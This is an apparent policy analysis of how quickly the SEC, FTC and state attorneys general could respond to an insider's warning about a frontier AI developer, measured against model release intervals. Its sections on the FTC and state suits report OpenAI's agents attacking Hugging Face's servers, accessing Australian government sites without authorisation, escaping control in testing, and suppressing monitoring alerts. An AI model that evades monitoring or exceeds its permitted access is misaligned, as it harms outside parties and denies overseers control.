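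Even if an insider could halve the length of the average case, which is a generous assumption, the SEC would still need more than 11 months to bring its first action, or about six release intervals.

### The complaint about OpenAI's agreements

In July 2024, whistleblowers wrote to Gensler, then the SEC's chair, to complain about the agreements that OpenAI had its employees sign, the *Washington Post* reported on 13 July. They alleged that the agreements made employees get the company's consent before giving information to federal regulators and waive their right to SEC whistleblower rewards. They also alleged that the non-disparagement terms contained no exception for reporting securities violations. SEC Rule 21F-17 forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible violation to the agency, and it specifically mentions confidentiality agreements.

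OpenAI had already changed some of its terms by then. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement. Altman apologised publicly, and within about a week OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not enforce those terms. It also removed them from its standard exit papers. Journalists and angry employees got this result in days without an order from a regulator, but only on the part of the problem they could see.

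The whistleblowers asked the SEC to inspect all of OpenAI's agreements, have the company remind its staff of their right to report, and fine it for each improper agreement. An SEC spokesperson declined to comment at the time. The agency isn't publicly known to have brought a case over the agreements, but it normally keeps its investigations confidential, so it may have questioned OpenAI privately.

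Complaints of this kind should be among the quickest for the SEC to handle, because the main evidence is the text of a contract. In September 2024 the agency announced settlements with seven other companies over agreements that discouraged whistleblowers. Those cases began before the OpenAI letter became public, so they are of little use for estimating how long a case takes after a tip, but they show that the SEC was still enforcing the rule.

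OpenAI made twelve frontier releases in the 28 months between the letter and mid-November 2026: o1, GPT-4.5, o3 and the nine models from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If the SEC had opened an investigation on the day the *Post* published its report and had taken the average 22.8 months, its first action would have come in early June 2026, after nine of the twelve releases.

The complaint was about a practice rather than a particular model, so a late order could still have been useful. The remedies the whistleblowers asked for would have made it safer for an employee to report a problem with the next model, though none would have delayed or changed a model.

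### Court orders, trading suspensions and quick settlements

The SEC can act in less than two years when investors' money is in immediate danger. It can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order, which bars the defendant from certain actions until the court can hold a fuller hearing. A judge can grant one within a day and, in urgent cases, without hearing from the defendant first. An order made without notice to the defendant lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The SEC often uses these orders, together with asset freezes, to stop suspected fraudsters from spending or hiding investors' money.

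The commissioners can also suspend trading in a security for up to ten business days, without a judge or a hearing. They do this, for instance, when they doubt that the public has accurate information about a company. They can't use the power effectively against OpenAI or Anthropic yet, because neither company's shares trade on a public market.

Neither power is well suited to dealing with an unsafe model. To get a restraining order, the SEC would have to show a judge that a securities violation was taking place. It might be able to do so if a developer were raising money by making a false claim about a new model. The judge would then probably stop the company from selling shares or repeating the claim, but the company could still release the model immediately if it was truthful about it.

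The SEC has also sometimes finished an ordinary case quickly. On 7 August 2018 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that he was considering taking the company private and had secured the funding. The SEC sued him on 27 September, 51 days later, and announced a settlement with him and Tesla two days after that. A judge's approval made the settlement binding on 16 October, 70 days after the tweet. That is longer than the median release interval but well within the range of OpenAI's release intervals since August 2025.

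The case against Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain with shares listed in New York, took longer. On 2 April 2020 the company disclosed that an internal investigation had found invented sales. The SEC charged it on 16 December, 258 days later, and Luckin agreed to pay a penalty of $180 million. On 31 January, a short seller had already publicised an anonymous report alleging the fraud. An insider who had sent the SEC the same allegations that day would have waited 320 days for charges.

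Both cases were easier to investigate than a warning about an AI model is likely to be. In Tesla's case, the disputed statement was public and a few words long, and the main question was whether the funding existed. Luckin had admitted the central facts. An AI case might move at a similar speed if a developer publicly claimed to have run a particular test and an insider had documents showing that it hadn't. Most disputes about safety would be harder, because the developer would have run some tests and the SEC would have to work out whether its optimistic description of the results was a lie.

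The Tesla settlement also shows that the SEC tends to get changes in how a company is run and how it speaks to investors, rather than in its products. Musk gave up the chairmanship for three years, Tesla agreed to appoint two new independent directors and supervise his public statements, and he and Tesla each paid $20 million, but the settlement did not require any changes to the cars.

### Review of share offerings

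The SEC's fastest regular contact with an AI developer may come from outside its enforcement division. Before selling shares to the public, a company must file a registration statement, which includes a prospectus describing the business and its risks. Staff in the Division of Corporation Finance usually send comments within about 30 days. The company replies with a revised version, and staff normally respond to each revision faster than they did to the original filing. A review with several rounds generally takes a few months.

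A company may also submit a draft confidentially, as OpenAI has done. Staff review it in much the same way, but the public cannot see it until the company files publicly. The company must do so at least 15 days before its road show, a series of meetings with possible investors. During the confidential period, an insider may be one of the few people who can compare the draft's claims with the company's test results.

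The review could slow down if the division has too few people or too many filings. The SEC Office of Inspector General (2025) audited the disclosure review programme and suggested that managers consider a plan for prioritising work in case of large staff cuts or a surge in workload.

An insider can bring a concern into this review by submitting an ordinary tip. Under the Enforcement Manual, staff routinely forward credible tips to another SEC division when they need its expertise. A specific tip would be much more useful than a general one. If an engineer can point to a sentence in the prospectus about testing and explain which test never took place, a reviewer can question the company straight away. First contact could then come in the next round of comments, perhaps within weeks. For a model with a window as long as GPT-6 Astra's, this might come before the release if the tip reached the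 right reviewer quickly.

Through its review of registration statements, the SEC can delay or block a sale of shares, but it can't order a company to hold back a product. By law a registration statement takes effect automatically 20 days after filing, but companies routinely include a clause that postpones this until the SEC is ready, so in practice they wait for the staff to finish. If a company goes ahead with a document the SEC considers false, the agency can begin proceedings for a stop order, which prevents the sale. Securities law protects investors, so a prospectus that accurately describes a dangerous model complies with it.

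When a developer gets an awkward question about its safety tests, the easiest response is usually to reword its public statements. It can soften a claim about testing or add a warning that its models may cause serious harm and expose it to lawsuits. Many technology companies already publish long lists of such warnings. The developer could then release the model on its planned date.

Some pressure on the release itself is still possible. The company is liable to investors for false statements in the prospectus, and its directors and the banks that sell the shares can be liable too unless they made a reasonable investigation. So the directors and banks have reason to ask about an insider's warning as soon as they hear of it, without waiting for the SEC. If they learn that a model due in three weeks has failed an important test, they may prefer postponing the launch to explaining the failure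 to investors in the middle of an offering. But they may also want the launch to go ahead, because a successful new model would help sell the shares.

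## The Federal Trade Commission: two investigations of AI developers

The FTC has investigated OpenAI twice, and its second investigation also covers Anthropic. In the first investigation, the FTC's earliest known formal demand came 105 days after an outside complaint in 2023. In the second, it came 90 days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach in 2026. Both waits are longer than the 56-day median between frontier releases. They are much shorter than the SEC's two-year average, but that average measures the time until an enforcement action, and the FTC has announced none in either case.

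### From complaint to order

Anyone can complain to the FTC, and staff can also open an investigation because of a news report. The FTC has no deadline for opening an investigation and does not have to reply to the person who complained. Staff normally keep investigations confidential, so an insider who warns the FTC may never learn whether it investigated.

Staff can start by asking a company to provide information voluntarily. To compel an answer, they send a civil investigative demand, which a commissioner must sign under a resolution of the full Commission. In November 2023 the Commission passed a resolution that covers AI products and services for ten years, so staff don't have to wait for a new vote to question an AI developer.

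The company must discuss the demand with FTC staff within about two weeks. It has up to 20 days to ask the commissioners to limit or cancel the demand, and they should rule within 40 days of the request, though they can take longer. So 60 days can pass before the company hands over a disputed document, which is slightly more than the median release interval. In August 2022 Amazon asked the commissioners to cancel demands for testimony from its founder, Jeff Bezos, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy. The commissioners refused about seven weeks later.

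Most companies would rather negotiate a narrower request or more time, partly because the FTC publishes petitions. If a company still refuses to answer, the FTC has to ask a federal judge to enforce the demand.

Staff may then close the matter, often without public notice, or ask the commissioners to approve a settlement or a lawsuit. The FTC publishes a proposed settlement for 30 days of comment before making it final. If the company contests the case, the FTC can sue in federal court or bring the case before its own administrative judge. The administrative hearing normally begins eight months after the complaint.

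### How long its cases have taken

The FTC publishes no average time for consumer-protection cases, so the best available evidence is the dates of individual ones.

| Company and subject | Earliest public date | First settlement or lawsuit | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equifax, data breach | 14 September 2017 (FTC confirms investigation) | 22 July 2019 | 676 days |
| Facebook, user data | 26 March 2018 (FTC confirms investigation) | 24 July 2019 | 485 days |
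| Zoom, security claims | 11 July 2019 (privacy group complains) | 9 November 2020 | 487 days |
| Amazon, Prime subscriptions | March 2021 (investigation begins) | 21 June 2023 | about 27 months |
| Evolv, AI weapon scanners | October 2023 (company discloses inquiry) | 26 November 2024 | about 13 months |

These are prominent cases that ended in action, so they are weak evidence about the typical complaint. Even the quickest took about seven times as long as the interval between frontier model releases.

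The Evolv case most closely resembles what an AI insider might report. The FTC alleged that the company had exaggerated how well its scanners could detect weapons while ignoring harmless objects. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but Evolv could keep selling the scanners.

Orders about safety practices can take longer still. The FTC began investigating LabMD, a medical laboratory, over its data security in 2010 and ordered it to overhaul its security programme in 2016. An appeals court threw out the order in 2018 because it required reasonable security without specifying which acts the company had to stop. An order requiring a developer to test its models "adequately" could fail for the same reason. An insider who can name the tests the developer skipped would help the FTC write a more specific order.

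### The first investigation of OpenAI

On 30 March 2023, 16 days after GPT-4 came out, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit research group, complained to the FTC about OpenAI. The group asked the agency to investigate the company and stop further commercial releases of its GPT models.

On 13 July the *Washington Post* published a demand that the FTC had sent to OpenAI that week. In the 20-page document, the FTC asked how the company handled personal data and developed its models, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms*. It also asked about a software fault that had exposed some customers' payment details, and about false statements that ChatGPT had made about real people. The complaint may have prompted the demand, but the FTC never said so, and ChatGPT was already attracting heavy press coverage. Altman complained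 that the request had begun with a leak. Without that leak, the public might not have known about the investigation.

The FTC moved fast enough for the pace of releases in 2023. Its demand became public 105 days after the complaint, and OpenAI released its next frontier model, GPT-4 Turbo, 116 days later, on 6 November. The agency therefore had almost four months to press its questions before that release. At OpenAI's recent pace, the company would make almost two releases in 105 days.

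As of December 2026, the FTC has not announced a lawsuit, settlement or closure in the case. OpenAI has made 14 frontier releases since the demand became public: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and the 12 that came after the whistleblowers' letter to the SEC.

The public record doesn't show whether the FTC's investigation of OpenAI is still open. In March 2025, Wayne requested the agency's file under the Freedom of Information Act (*FTC Investigation of OpenAI*, 2025). The FTC acknowledged the request, but the published correspondence contained no records as of April. The agency may have withheld them because the investigation was open, or it may have been slow to respond. Under FTC rules, a company that has heard nothing in writing from staff for a year may stop preserving documents for an investigation, so the 2023 case could have ended without an announcement.

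Politics may have contributed. The FTC sent the demand under Lina Khan, whom President Biden had appointed as chair. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review investigations begun under Biden to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. An investigation that takes several years can easily outlast the leadership that opened it, and this is more likely when an insider reports late in a presidential term.

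### The investigation of 2026

The FTC usually declines to comment on its investigations, as it did when it first questioned OpenAI. On 30 September 2026, however, it confirmed the inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies.

Accounts conflict on when the investigation began. According to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, an FTC spokesperson said the agency had opened it over the summer. Constantin (2026) reports in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* that a senior official told the *New York Post* that the chair, Andrew Ferguson, had initiated it "a few weeks ago". The official also said it predated the Hugging Face attack. Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026), however, cites the *Post* as saying the inquiry had been under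 way for months.

A source quoted in The Indian Express said the FTC took "early steps" before OpenAI's disclosure, around 21 July, of its part in the attack. These versions can be reconciled if staff began informally and Ferguson later made the investigation official. On this account, at least 12 weeks passed between the first steps and the first compulsory demand. The 90 days between Hugging Face's disclosure and the demands are therefore a poor measure of how quickly the FTC reacts to news, because the FTC was already interested before the news.

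The table sets the known dates beside the frontier releases of the two companies.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 0 |
| 24 July | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5 | 8 |
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.1 | 47 |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra | 49 |
| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 | 68 |
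| 30 September | FTC confirms the investigation | 76 |
| 14 October | FTC sends demands for documents | 90 |
| 26 October | FTC demands testimony from Anthropic executives | 102 |
| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | 116 |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 124 |

The two companies made four frontier releases between the disclosure and the demands for documents, and two more in the five weeks after the demands. The demands ran to more than 50 pages for each company. They covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

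An FTC spokesperson confirmed the document demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. On the same day, eight states sued OpenAI over harm to minors.

The demands for testimony followed 12 days later. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that people at other AI companies had received them too. The agency didn't say which companies, and it hasn't named the Anthropic executives. By 4 November the FTC had set no public date for the testimony and taken no formal action against either developer, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). No later step appears to have become public.

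This is quick by the FTC's own standards. The Amazon investigation was well over a year old when the company challenged the demands for its executives' testimony. But the request covers incidents, safeguards, advertising and privacy, so it will produce many documents, which staff have to read before they can question executives usefully. Ferguson has said that if someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. If the FTC holds developers responsible on this basis, it may be able to spend less time working out why an agent behaved as it did. It would still have to show that consumers suffered harm, or were likely to, which may be difficult because the July attack hit another company's servers.

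Anthropic's filing for its public offering warns investors that the FTC's inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models. Its directors and banks therefore have a reason to follow the investigation long before the FTC issues any order. Anthropic still launched Fable 5.2 two weeks after the FTC demanded its executives' testimony.

### Testimony from the evaluator

The FTC also wants information from METR, which has analysed incidents involving both developers' agents. The agency plans to compel testimony from METR and the companies' executives, according to Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes METR as under investigation, although METR develops no frontier models.

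METR's evidence could save the FTC time, because METR has already sorted the technical records and explained them. It may also be more recent than anything in the companies' first replies. According to ITPro, METR will assess alignment and monitoring under its November agreement with OpenAI, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A demand to METR could therefore get the FTC information about a model still in training.

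However, developers may share less with an evaluator if they expect the government to question it. After the FTC announced its interest in METR, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let evaluators work inside their offices, so the prospect has not deterred them so far. They could still narrow that access when the agreements come up for renewal.

### Whether an insider played a part

No public account of the 2026 investigation mentions a report from an insider. Officials say Ferguson was already concerned about AI companies and that the Hugging Face attack made the matter more urgent. The incidents became public mainly because companies disclosed them. Ferguson co-chairs a White House task force that has ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, which gives officials a source of information other than employees. An insider might still have helped confidentially, since the FTC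 has not explained what prompted its early steps.

At its 2023 pace, the FTC would probably have responded too late even to an early warning. Constantin, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI's agents had already probed Hugging Face in May. If an employee had told the FTC about it on 31 May, a first demand 105 days later would have reached OpenAI on 13 September, after the July attack and ten days after the release of GPT-6 Astra.

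The best-known insider warning to the FTC came in July 2022, when Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, sent a complaint about the company's security practices to the FTC, the SEC and the Justice Department. Twitter was already subject to an FTC order over its handling of user data, so the agency already had grounds to question the company about its compliance. Three years later the FTC had announced no penalty over his allegations.

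The FTC can make first contact much faster when a company is already under an order, though it has to finish a slow case to get one. FTC settlements typically last 20 years and require the company to answer written questions about its compliance within ten to fourteen days. If OpenAI or Anthropic settled the present case on such terms and an insider later warned about the same practices, the FTC could compel an answer within one release interval.

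### Injunctions before the agency's own case is decided

The FTC can sometimes get a binding order before it finishes its case. Under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, it can ask a federal judge for a temporary restraining order or a preliminary injunction when it has reason to believe that a company is breaking the law or is about to. The words "about to" could cover an AI launch that is still some weeks away. If the FTC plans to try the case before its own administrative judge, it must file its administrative complaint within 20 days of the court's order, or the order lapses. Staff therefore need to have most of the case ready when they go to court.

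The judge weighs how likely the FTC is to win and whether an injunction serves the public interest. In cases of plain fraud, judges have often granted restraining orders very quickly. In September 2024 the FTC announced that courts had temporarily halted several businesses that used claims about AI to sell dubious money-making schemes. Those orders, like the SEC's emergency orders, protected customers' money.

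Judges can also work fast in disputes with large companies. On 12 June 2023 the FTC asked a court to stop Microsoft from buying the games publisher Activision Blizzard. One judge issued a restraining order the next day. Another held a five-day hearing that month and refused the injunction on 10 July, 28 days after the FTC filed. This was a competition case, but it came under the same section of the Act. The litigation took half the median release interval, but the FTC had been examining the deal since early 2022.

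When an insider warns the FTC about an AI developer, most of the delay is likely to come before the agency files a complaint, and its length depends on what the insider alleges. Deception is the simpler legal theory. The FTC must show that the company made a claim that was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and that mattered to their choices. For example, a developer's website might promise that outside experts test every model for biological risks before release, while an engineer has emails showing that the next model will skip this step. The engineer could supply the emails and a sworn statement in a few days. Staff would need to check that the documents were genuine, draft a complaint and get the commissioners' votes. They could plausibly do this within 56 days, although the FTC has never brought such a case against a frontier developer.

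As with the SEC, the company could reword its public statements and release the model anyway. It also may not have made any false claims about the model before launch, because developers usually advertise a model on or after its release date. An insider would then need to base a deception complaint on a general promise the company has already made about its testing or safeguards.

Unfairness is a better fit for a dangerous model. The FTC must show that a practice causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid it, and that its benefits don't outweigh the harm. An insider could provide the test results, but the FTC would also need experts to explain how a bad score leads to injury. The developer would reply with its own experts and evidence of the model's benefits. The FTC had difficulty with the injury requirement when it sued Kochava, a company that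 sells location data, in August 2022 over the danger that buyers could track people to places such as clinics. A judge dismissed the complaint in May 2023 because it hadn't adequately alleged that this injury was likely. The FTC revised its allegations, and the judge let the case continue in February 2024, almost 18 months after it began.

An insider could therefore supply enough evidence for an injunction in the time between two model releases if the case depends on proving a clear false promise. The insider's documents alone would rarely be enough in a case about how dangerous a model is.

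### Compulsory industry studies

Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the agency require companies to answer questions for a study, even if it doesn't suspect any of them of breaking the law. These studies produce answers quickly, but they don't lead directly to an enforcement order.

On 25 January 2024, after a 3–0 vote, the agency used this power to order Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI to provide information about the big technology companies' investments in AI developers. The companies had 45 days to respond, and the FTC's questions included how the partnerships affected decisions about new product releases. Khan described the aim as finding out whether the partnerships gave dominant firms undue influence (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). FTC staff published their report on 17 January 2025, 358 days after the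 orders. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 during that time.

The study of companion chatbots started faster. On 14 August 2025, Reuters published details of an internal Meta document that permitted the company's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Twenty-eight days later, on 11 September, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character Technologies, to explain how they tested such products for harm to young users. The FTC didn't attribute the study to the document, and parents had also been suing chatbot companies, but the timing suggests the agency can move quickly when internal evidence is already public. Companies usually have 45 days to respond, so the answers were due around 26 October. OpenAI released its next frontier model, GPT-5.1, on 12 November.

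The FTC still uses this method. On 28 October 2026 it ordered nine companies to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay, according to National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* (2026). The companies have 45 days to answer and can petition to limit or cancel the orders. The FTC's definition of a document includes employees' chats, messages on their own devices and material in AI tools such as ChatGPT and Claude, so FTC staff may need much longer to read a full reply than to order one. The agency criticised its 2024 pricing study for questioning consultancies instead of the businesses that set the prices. An insider can help FTC staff avoid that mistake by telling them which company, team or document to ask about.

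If the FTC were warned about a practice such as shortened testing, a study could be its quickest useful tool. The FTC could ask every frontier developer how many days it tested each recent model and what it left out, and have answers within about one release interval if nobody petitioned. The vote to order the study would probably be quick too, because only Ferguson and one other commissioner, Mark Meador, voted on the October orders. To make a developer test for longer, the FTC would still have to open an investigation and prove a violation.

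## State attorneys general: subpoenas, lawsuits and warning letters

State attorneys general have moved against OpenAI faster than federal agencies have. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, 123 days after Hugging Face disclosed its breach. By then the FTC had only demanded documents and testimony. Florida, Oregon and eight other states have also sued OpenAI. No court has yet ordered the company to change anything in these cases, and no public account links them to a change in a release. The quickest step a state has taken against an AI developer was a letter California sent xAI two days after it began investigating the company's chatbot, Grok.

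### From complaint to lawsuit

An insider who writes to a state attorney general will usually reach the consumer-protection staff, who also handle complaints about car repairs and unpaid refunds. Staff forward many complaints to the company and ask it to reply. If a complaint suggests a more serious problem, they can open an investigation. Most states let the attorney general issue a subpoena or civil investigative demand without a judge's approval, and no commissioners have to vote. A company can ask a court to narrow or cancel the demand, but most prefer to negotiate, as they do with the FTC.

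The attorney general then decides whether to sue. Some states must first warn the company and wait, generally five days in New York and ten in Oregon. A company that wants to avoid a lawsuit can sign an assurance of voluntary compliance, a written promise that the state can enforce, or agree to a judgment that binds it once a judge approves. Otherwise, the state has to win at trial or persuade a judge to grant a temporary injunction.

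Public evidence can shorten an investigation. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, said he sued OpenAI because of incidents across the country, not a specific incident in his state, according to KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026).

### Why joint investigations take longer

When many states investigate a company together, a few lead offices usually draft the subpoena, negotiate with the company and share the documents with the rest. This gives small states access to lawyers and experts they couldn't afford alone. But each attorney general enforces a different statute and must approve the complaint and any settlement separately, so the group tends to move only as fast as its more cautious members.

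State attorneys general took nearly two years to investigate and sue Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, even though an insider had supplied documents. On 5 October 2021, Frances Haugen, a former employee, testified to Congress about Meta's internal studies. A group of attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people 44 days later, on 18 November. They sued on 24 October 2023, 705 days after that announcement, which is about the SEC's average time to a first enforcement action.

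Haugen's documents helped the states open the investigation quickly, but the states still needed their own evidence. According to DoingItLocal's *ATTORNEY GENERAL TONG, BIPARTISAN COALITION OF ATTORNEYS GENERAL SUE META* (2023), much of the federal complaint relied on confidential material, and it also drew on public sources, including former employees' disclosures. Thirty-three states joined that complaint, and others sued in their own courts.

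Meta settled on 26 August 2026, 1,742 days after the investigation began. At its recent pace, OpenAI would make about 31 frontier releases in that time. Meta agreed to pay 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories up to $17.1 billion, according to News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026). It must also change its products, for example by setting a default two-hour daily limit for users under 18, and give an independent auditor wide access to information. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) reports that some terms will tighten if YouTube, TikTok and Snap accept similar ones. A settlement with an AI developer could include the same kind of condition, since a company that has to test its models for longer will worry about rivals that don't.

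A state that sues alone can also wait years for a result. New Mexico filed its own suit against Meta in December 2023, and in August 2026 a court ordered the company to pay $567 million to repair the harm.

### OpenAI in 2026

The table lists the known state actions against OpenAI and the frontier release that followed each one.

| State or group | First known step in 2026 | Lawsuit | OpenAI's next frontier release |
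|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | Criminal investigation, April | 1 June | GPT-5.6 Sol, 38 days after the suit |
| 42 attorneys general | Subpoena, 12 June | None as a group | GPT-5.6 Sol, 27 days after the subpoena |
| Alabama | Subpoena, late August | None announced | GPT-6 Astra, 3 to 15 days after the subpoena |
| Eight states | Lawsuits | 14 October | GPT-6.2 Astra, 34 days after the suits |
| California | Subpoena, October | 16 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, one day after the suit |
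| Oregon | Lawsuit | 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra, on the same day |

In December 2025, a coalition of 42 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that the letter cited at least six deaths and asked for stronger safeguards and testing. About six months later, on 12 June 2026, New York's office sent OpenAI a subpoena for documents on advertising, health data, minors, and the tendency of models to flatter users, according to Lyn (2026) in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*. OpenAI said it was cooperating. The coalition has not sued as a group.

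The attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued on 14 October, 124 days after the subpoena, each in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). Sources that count nine states include Florida, which had sued in June. Some of the eight probably belonged to the coalition, which included most states. Suing separately let each act without waiting for the others to agree on a joint complaint.

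It is unclear how much the subpoena contributed to these suits. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026), the complaints refer to wrongful-death cases that families had already brought against OpenAI and to reported cybersecurity incidents. An attorney general could have found both without a subpoena, so the 124 days may be a poor measure of how long the states needed to gather evidence.

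The eight states want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want the courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values, according to Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). If a court granted this, it would affect models long before their release. A judge would first have to decide what counts as a self-improving model and what proof of alignment is enough, which researchers dispute. The states also want to stop OpenAI from calling ChatGPT safe for young people. That request would be much easier to grant and would not affect the release schedule.

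Oregon's suit is also mainly about young users. The state alleges that users can easily get around the protections in the teen version of ChatGPT, and it wants stronger safeguards and at least $2.035 billion in damages. OpenAI says it will keep adding safeguards and that AI policies should apply to the whole industry.

### Florida's request to stop new models

Florida filed a civil suit one to two months after opening a criminal investigation. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened the investigation in April 2026 over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, after prosecutors had reviewed the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. On 1 June he sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings.

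Several pieces of Florida's evidence come from insiders, though none is known to have come from a confidential tip. According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT* (2026), the case draws on the diary of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and testimony by a former board member, Tasha McCauley, which both became public at a trial in May. The complaint also repeats the *Washington Post*'s account, by then almost two years old, of the rushed safety tests of GPT-4o.

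OpenAI then moved the case to federal court on 2 July. A company can do this without asking permission, and the state court has to stop work until a federal judge decides where the case belongs. OpenAI argued that one of the ten counts depended on a federal children's privacy law. Florida replied that it was suing only under state law and that OpenAI's real purpose was delay. The judge had sent the case back to state court by 14 September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The case was out of state court for up to 74 days, and OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in that time. Other companies can do the same, although a state that sues only under its own law has a good chance of getting its case back.

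Two weeks later, on 28 September, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction. He first requested an order that OpenAI stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval from outside the company. No other state has come closer to asking a judge for a quick order delaying a frontier model. He also asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from marketing it as safe.

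To get an injunction, a party usually has to prove that it will suffer irreparable harm without one. Uthmeier argues that the state doesn't have to prove this because the law he is enforcing expressly authorises injunctions, so he need only show that he is likely to win, according to WPTV's *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT* (2026). If the judge agrees, Florida won't have to prove what a future model would do, which is the hardest part of an argument about one. The judge could still decide that a state consumer law doesn't cover how a company in California trains its models.

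When a case is already open, an insider's public statement can reach a judge quickly. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former OpenAI researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Florida quoted him in its motion to the court 20 days later, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). His post was about the companies' general conduct, so the state had no technical claim to check.

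OpenAI announced its September training pause on the Friday before the motion, so the motion can't have caused it. The company cited the pause in its reply to Uthmeier. By early December, more than nine weeks after the filing, no ruling had been reported, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime. The agreements it signed with four assessment organisations in November partly meet Florida's demands, since outsiders will examine its systems, but they are not known to give anyone outside the company power to approve or reject a model.

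### Alabama, California and the July intrusion

Alabama's attorney general made the first known formal demand about the Hugging Face breach. *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* orders OpenAI to produce documents under the state's deceptive trade practices law. The subpoena is dated August and cites a Hugging Face report as it stood on 19 August, so Alabama sent it between 34 and 46 days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. That is about half the time the FTC took to send its demands, and less than the median release interval. GPT-6 Astra still came out within about two weeks of the subpoena, probably before OpenAI had produced much of the material.

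Two of the 16 requests in Alabama's subpoena tell OpenAI to identify every employee, officer and agent who has raised a concern about the safety or security of any model testing, and to produce all documents about those concerns. Investigators could therefore learn of a warning that an engineer gave only to a manager, without waiting for a tip. OpenAI also has to list its internal critics, and some employees may be less willing to put a concern in writing if they expect to be named.

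The other requests cover the model involved, OpenAI's safety measures and any similar intrusions. Alabama relied on OpenAI's blog post, Hugging Face's technical report and a Reuters article. The state has not announced a lawsuit.

California went further and sued OpenAI on 16 November. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, had served a subpoena in October, so at most 46 days passed between the subpoena and the lawsuit. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though not all of these incidents were attacks on outsiders. The complaint also cites unauthorised access to Australian government websites in June, before the Hugging Face breach.

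Some of California's evidence was only weeks old. Bonta's complaint used OpenAI's early October report that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. The company had itself published much of the material used against it. A developer that publishes less would be harder to sue this quickly, and a case against it would depend more on documents from insiders.

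Bonta is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a whole community. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents and test them in secure environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). Such an order could affect every later model. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 for each violation. That would total only $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but courts can count violations in other ways. In New Mexico's case against Meta, a jury found 75,000 violations at up to $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million.

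### Letters before lawsuits

Attorneys general, even in large groups, can send a letter much sooner than they can issue a subpoena or file a lawsuit. Eleven days after Reuters published Meta's internal chatbot rules in August 2025, California Attorney General Bonta and 44 other attorneys general wrote to 12 AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, warning that they would hold them accountable for harm to children. The California Attorney General's Office lists the signatories in *Attorney General Bonta Warns AI Companies*. The letter imposed no requirement, so the signatories had little to negotiate. The FTC ordered its study of the same products 28 days after the Reuters report.

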